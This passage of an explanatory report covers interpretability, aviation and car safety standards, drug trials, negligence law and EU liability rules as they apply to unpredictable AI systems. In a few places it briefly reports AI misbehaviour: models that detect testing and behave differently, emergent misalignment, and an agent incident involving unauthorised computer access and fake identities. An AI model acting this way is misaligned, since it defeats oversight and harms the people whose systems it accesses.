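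Cyc's expressive language also made reasoning slow. The team added more than 1,100 specialised methods, such as one for balancing chemical equations. A general method was supposed to handle whatever these couldn't, but Lenat admitted that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off.

It is hard to say how well all this worked. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes an earlier review complaining that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's abilities and limits. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that researchers still haven't settled how far a system can get without Cyc's kind of common sense. The paper also acknowledges great progress on tasks Lenat had intended Cyc for, including translation and speech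 understanding. Much of that progress came from neural networks and other technologies, including large databases of facts that resemble one of Lenat's early ideas.

Chaudhri and colleagues still prefer written rules where the rules are already available and mistakes are costly, as in calculating income tax, where a legislature has written them. Cyc's team had to write the rules for common sense itself because nobody had written them down, and it found that hiring more people generally lowered its total output.

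### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, thinks the failure of projects like Cyc fits a general pattern in the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes how researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the system. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computation.

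His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that needed much more computation beat methods that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Stockfish also fits the pattern, because its network outperformed rules that experts had refined for twelve years.

Sutton's history is good evidence about performance, but it doesn't show that the winning method has to be unreadable. His chess example, Deep Blue, won mostly by searching, and its programmers could read its criterion. When a system learns its criterion, programmers no longer write it themselves. Stockfish's newer inputs also suggest that human knowledge can still help a learned system. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) makes the related objection that scale is necessary but can't explain recent progress by itself.

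*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) accepts Sutton's history but draws a different conclusion about rules. It argues that logical descriptions of language failed because people had to write them, and people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. If this is right, language models could revive rule-based systems by writing the rules. It would still be difficult to work out how thousands of rules affect each other, as it was for XCON's maintainers.

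*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that people relied on explicit rules because computation was scarce. For example, a driver can't calculate the path of every nearby car, so traffic lights simplify the problem. But this overlooks that traffic lights also let drivers know what others are supposed to do. Even drivers with unlimited computing power might want to keep the lights for that reason.

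### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people usually don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she wrote that when data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones.

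One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score whose formula is secret and which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules found this one:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
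3. Otherwise, if they have more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can use it to work out exactly what it will predict for any defendant, and can see that it treats young men more harshly and object to that. The computer learned the rules from data, so learned models aren't always opaque. But both methods were right only about two times in three. The comparison may show mainly that the columns contain little information about future arrests, in which case a complicated model couldn't predict much better.

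Rudin also gave a general reason to expect readable models to exist. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. D'Amour and colleagues found this abundance of models worrying, but it may also allow an engineer to find one simple enough to read.

People can also find mistakes in a readable model that don't show up in its test scores. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It added up a separate, visible contribution from each fact about the patient and from some pairs of facts, and it was at least as accurate as several more opaque methods. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, probably because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have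 sent home the patients who needed that care, but doctors could see the error and correct it.

This is strong evidence against using an opaque model for tables of data without first trying a readable one. It doesn't extend to photographs, sound or ordinary text, where each input means very little on its own. Nobody has found a short list of rules that would let a program hold a conversation. For photographs, Rudin and her colleagues have built a more readable network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, with a loss of up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. People can see which patches the network matched, but it compares them using features it learned, so they may not see why two patches matched.

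### Readable products of search

Engineers can also use an opaque system to search for a solution and keep only a readable result. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm that uses language models to generate changes to a program.

Google used it to improve the way its data centres assign jobs to machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's formula for ranking the machines was:

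score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of its free processing capacity and half of its free memory. A machine on which the job would use a quarter of the free processing capacity and three quarters of the free memory scores about −4.3, so the first machine is the better choice. The formula gives higher scores to machines with plenty of room and lower scores to those where the job would use up one resource and leave the other idle. An engineer can see this in a few minutes and can work out the score for any job by hand.

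Google says the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. The company preferred the formula to a network trained by trial and error because the formula performed better and was easier to understand and debug.

A readable program doesn't always have a predictable result, though. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for such numbers. The code it evolved for this was a search procedure. Nobody could have learned the answer by reading that code, although mathematicians could easily check the answer once they had it.

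### Networks trained to be legible

Another approach is to make the network easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing almost all of their weights to zero. Each unit could then depend on only a few others, so researchers had far fewer connections to follow.

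One of their models had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers traced this ability to a handful of parts. One unit detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end of the text. To check the explanation, the researchers removed everything else, and the remaining parts could still do the task.

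Across a set of simple tasks, the parts of the sparse models responsible for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with a similar average error. But Gao and colleagues estimated that the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. That may be affordable for a small model, but not for one that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, unless researchers find a much more efficient method.

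### When there is too much to read

All of these methods work best when their readable output is short. A judge can memorise four rules, and a programmer can study the roughly 1,100 lines of Stockfish's 2020 scoring file in a few days. A professional team found XCON's 6,200 rules hard to maintain. If anyone managed to translate a language model into readable code, the result might be far longer.

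How much this matters depends on what the reader needs to find out. People could trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading its 17 million lines because the kernel could check it against an exact theorem. XCON's maintainers had no exact statement of a correct order for every possible customer, so they had to understand how the rules worked together, which took more than being able to read each rule.

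## What do safety standards and the law demand of designers?

Engineers who write software for airliners have to state in advance exactly what counts as correct, which XCON's maintainers couldn't do. They usually follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept. They start from the requirements for the aircraft, work out requirements for the software, break these into more detailed ones, and write code to satisfy them. They also record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it, so an inspector can trace any line back to the reason for it.

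Suppose the toy robot had to meet this standard, and one requirement was that it must stop if an obstacle is closer than 30 centimetres or something presses its bumper. The code might be a single line:

if distance < 30 or bumper pressed, then stop

The engineers base their tests on the requirement, perhaps placing obstacles at 29, 30 and 31 centimetres. They then check coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have exercised. For software whose failure could cause a crash, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself:

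| Closer than 30 cm? | Bumper pressed? | Does the robot stop? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |

If a line of code never runs during the tests, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. Checking coverage therefore helps engineers catch behaviour that nobody asked for, but it doesn't let them predict everything the program will do. Modules can still interact in unexpected ways, as Parnas warned.

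This method doesn't work for a trained network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. People can't interpret the weights, so they can't link each one to a requirement. Measuring coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent. For example, the robot that drove into the pale sofa would have passed a coverage check after being tested on one picture of a dark sofa.

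Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because they follow the statistical patterns of the training data. This claim is reasonable for inputs that resemble the training data, but not for unfamiliar inputs, on which D'Amour's 50 networks often disagreed.

### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to justify a network by its data and training, an approach it calls learning assurance, because they can't justify its individual weights. Developers have to show that their examples cover the conditions in which the system will operate, test the network on separate data, and estimate numerically how much worse it might do on new inputs. They must also show that the network behaves the same way after they move it from the training computers to the aircraft's computers.

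The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. One is a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests an efficient cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company chose it as a trial partly because little can go wrong, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. Its first approvals will cover only learned systems.

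Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A and B. Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly writing a standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, whose first edition will cover only levels C and D. They haven't agreed on guidance for the stricter levels. This is understandable, because testing alone would require a very large number of failure-free hours to show that a level A system is safe.

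SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) contains the group's review of existing standards. The group later planned to publish the new standard in mid-2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on systems that learn by trial and error is due in June 2027.

EASA's own rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes a planned second proposal that would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency published further draft guidance, which adds learning by trial and error, symbolic AI and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). The consultation on this draft closed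 in August.

The two regulators also differ over what evidence matters most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the joint standard focuses too much on how developers produce a network and too little on the finished network. D'Amour's 50 networks support the FAA's view, since they behaved differently even though the same process produced them all. But tests can't cover every input, so regulators have good reason to examine the data and the training too.

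In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need approval if people fully and independently verify its output. Under this exception, which resembles Parnas's rule about heuristics, an engineer could use an unpredictable program to help design a part, provided that somebody checks the part.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, a car safety standard published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, either because a working system isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. For example, an automatic braking system may not recognise a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of cardboard, even though every component is working as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a failed sensor.

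Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards. They also search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving tests until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Snow was an unknown hazard for the delivery robot.

This is a more realistic aim than foreseeing every situation, and it suits learned systems better than tracing each line of code does. But it is hard to know when to stop searching, because nobody can count the hazards they haven't found.

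### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is the best-known exception to Parnas's view that we can't trust a device unless we know how it works. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody has established how it steadies a patient's mood. Regulators require good evidence that a drug is effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but not an explanation of how it works.

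They can do this because of controlled trials. Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 patients to two equal groups, and 100 die on a new drug while 150 die on a placebo. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought of. If the drug did nothing, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a thousand. The researchers don't need to know anything about the drug's chemistry to conclude that it saves lives.

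The result of a drug trial remains useful because the drug stays the same. A company can't change the molecule after the trial and sell the new one under the old approval. Human bodies also change slowly, so next year's patients will probably respond much as this year's did.

Trials still miss some side effects, so companies and regulators keep collecting evidence after approval. A side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its American approval, when a longer trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

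A general-purpose AI model meets these conditions only in part. Researchers can run a controlled trial of a model for one purpose, such as helping doctors read scans, but they learn little from it about the model's legal advice. Developers also update their models often, and because of effects like emergent misalignment, a trial of one version may be a poor guide to the next. Unlike a drug, a model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

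A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can measure misbehaviour within days, as OpenAI did after releasing GPT-5.4, while a drug company may wait years for reports from doctors. The developer loses this advantage when users download the model and run it themselves.

### How much assurance is there?

Aviation regulators can state how rare a catastrophic failure must be, but nobody has comparable figures for general-purpose AI. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risks as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

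Some developers do publish numbers, such as OpenAI's forecasts from simulated releases, but these don't establish what rate of misbehaviour would be acceptable.

Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A drug company with similar doubts about its product would normally have to provide better evidence before selling it, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary.

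### What a careful person would have foreseen

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the designer was negligent. In English law, and in many systems based on it, people are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care to avoid harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. They can be negligent even if they did not foresee exactly how the harm would happen.

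In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, which caused an explosion, and he fell in and was badly burned. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child playing with the lamps might be burned in some way.

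Two cases about the ship *Wagon Mound*, which spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, show how much liability depends on what the defendant should have known. The oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. In 1961 the court rejected the wharf owner's claim because, on the evidence it had, the defendants could not reasonably have known that oil spread on water would burn. In a separate claim in 1966, the owners of two damaged ships presented different evidence, and the court decided that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. It found no good reason to ignore that risk, because stopping the spill would have been easy.

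In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a $10,000 monitor would eliminate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million accident. The expected loss is $50,000, which is more than the monitor costs, so leaving it out is negligent.

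These tests don't require exact prediction. In a case like the Mythos 5 incident, a court would ask whether the people running the agent could reasonably have foreseen unauthorised access to somebody's computer, not whether they could have foreseen the fake identities. The tests are harder to apply when a system's behaviour changes in ways that surprise even experts, and Hand's formula is little help when nobody can estimate P.

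### Products that go on learning

Someone hurt by a learned system may be unable to show that anybody was careless. Product liability law helps because liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether its maker was at fault. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

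According to the directive's preamble, which explains its aims, a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

Suppose a household robot keeps learning in its owner's home, starts driving faster, and breaks a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, as a toaster maker might, if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls. Being able to send the robot updates is enough to count as control.

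The visitor would normally have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the technology is so complicated that proving this is excessively difficult, the visitor has to show only that it is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such technology, and adds that claimants don't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. An opaque design can therefore make a case harder for the manufacturer to defend.

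The manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so it isn't enough that the manufacturer's own engineers didn't know. The relevant period also includes any time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a company that can still update its robot can't safely ignore research published after the sale.

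It is unclear how far this defence will help the makers of learned systems. A maker can plausibly say that nobody could have found a single defective response among trillions of possible ones, but ordinary tests might have revealed a tendency to respond dangerously in some situations. For example, a company that fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code in 2024 would have struggled to show that the defect was impossible to discover. It could have pointed out that nobody had yet reported emergent misalignment, but asking the chatbot a few unrelated questions would have exposed the problem.

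EU countries can also exclude this defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary will limit it for medicines, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from 9 December. Governments have until 9 December to put the rules into national law. Around August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress.

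The directive does not cover all harm. Only individuals can claim for their losses, and they can't claim for damage to property used exclusively for work. If an AI agent damaged a company's computers, the company would need to rely on other laws. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could exclude some accidents during testing.

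The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have revived calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." European politicians disagree about whether to bring the directive back.

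### The EU AI Act

Liability rules mostly apply after somebody has suffered harm, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take precautions beforehand. They must identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks, though they don't have to predict every output. They must also keep records, allow human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date:

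| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It also lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks the duties are meant to address. Lawmakers had therefore identified the problem before engineers agreed on how to show they had dealt with it.

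Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to leave an old system alone, even when a new version would be safer. But a company can't make major changes to a system and still use its original release date to claim the exemption. Aircraft are mostly outside the Act's direct requirements, but EU officials must take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules. Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

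### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would undermine our usual ways of holding people responsible. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on what it learns in use, so its makers and operators can't predict or fully control it.
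3. Therefore, it isn't fair to hold them responsible for what it does as a result.

The machine can't take the blame either, so nobody is responsible. Matthias thought this threatened both ordinary morality and the legal idea of liability.

The argument depends on what "knowing enough" means. If it means predicting the machine's exact actions, the second step is often true, but the first is too demanding. The workmen's employer in Edinburgh was liable for burns from an explosion that nobody had expected. If it means foreseeing only the general kind of harm, the first step is much more plausible, but the second is often false, because a company that sells a fast, heavy robot knows that the robot might run into someone.

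A common reply to Matthias is that people choose to release a system they know is unpredictable, and they can answer for that choice. Someone who keeps a tiger in a garden can't predict whom it will bite or when, but is still responsible for keeping it there. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson made the related argument that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design and use such machines and who must answer for them.

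This reply is convincing about the decision to take a risk, but it doesn't show that every accident is somebody's fault. Suppose one company tests a robot for a year, fits a reliable emergency brake and watches for problems after release, while another sells its robot untested. If both robots injure someone in the same bizarre way, the law might require both companies to pay compensation, but it would be unfair to blame them equally. The first company may have done nothing wrong, like the maker of a carefully tested drug that turns out to have a very rare side effect.

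Blame is also hard to divide when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into a product. The directive allows an injured person to claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage, and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves. This protects the injured person, but the companies may still be unable to work out whose decision led to the accident.
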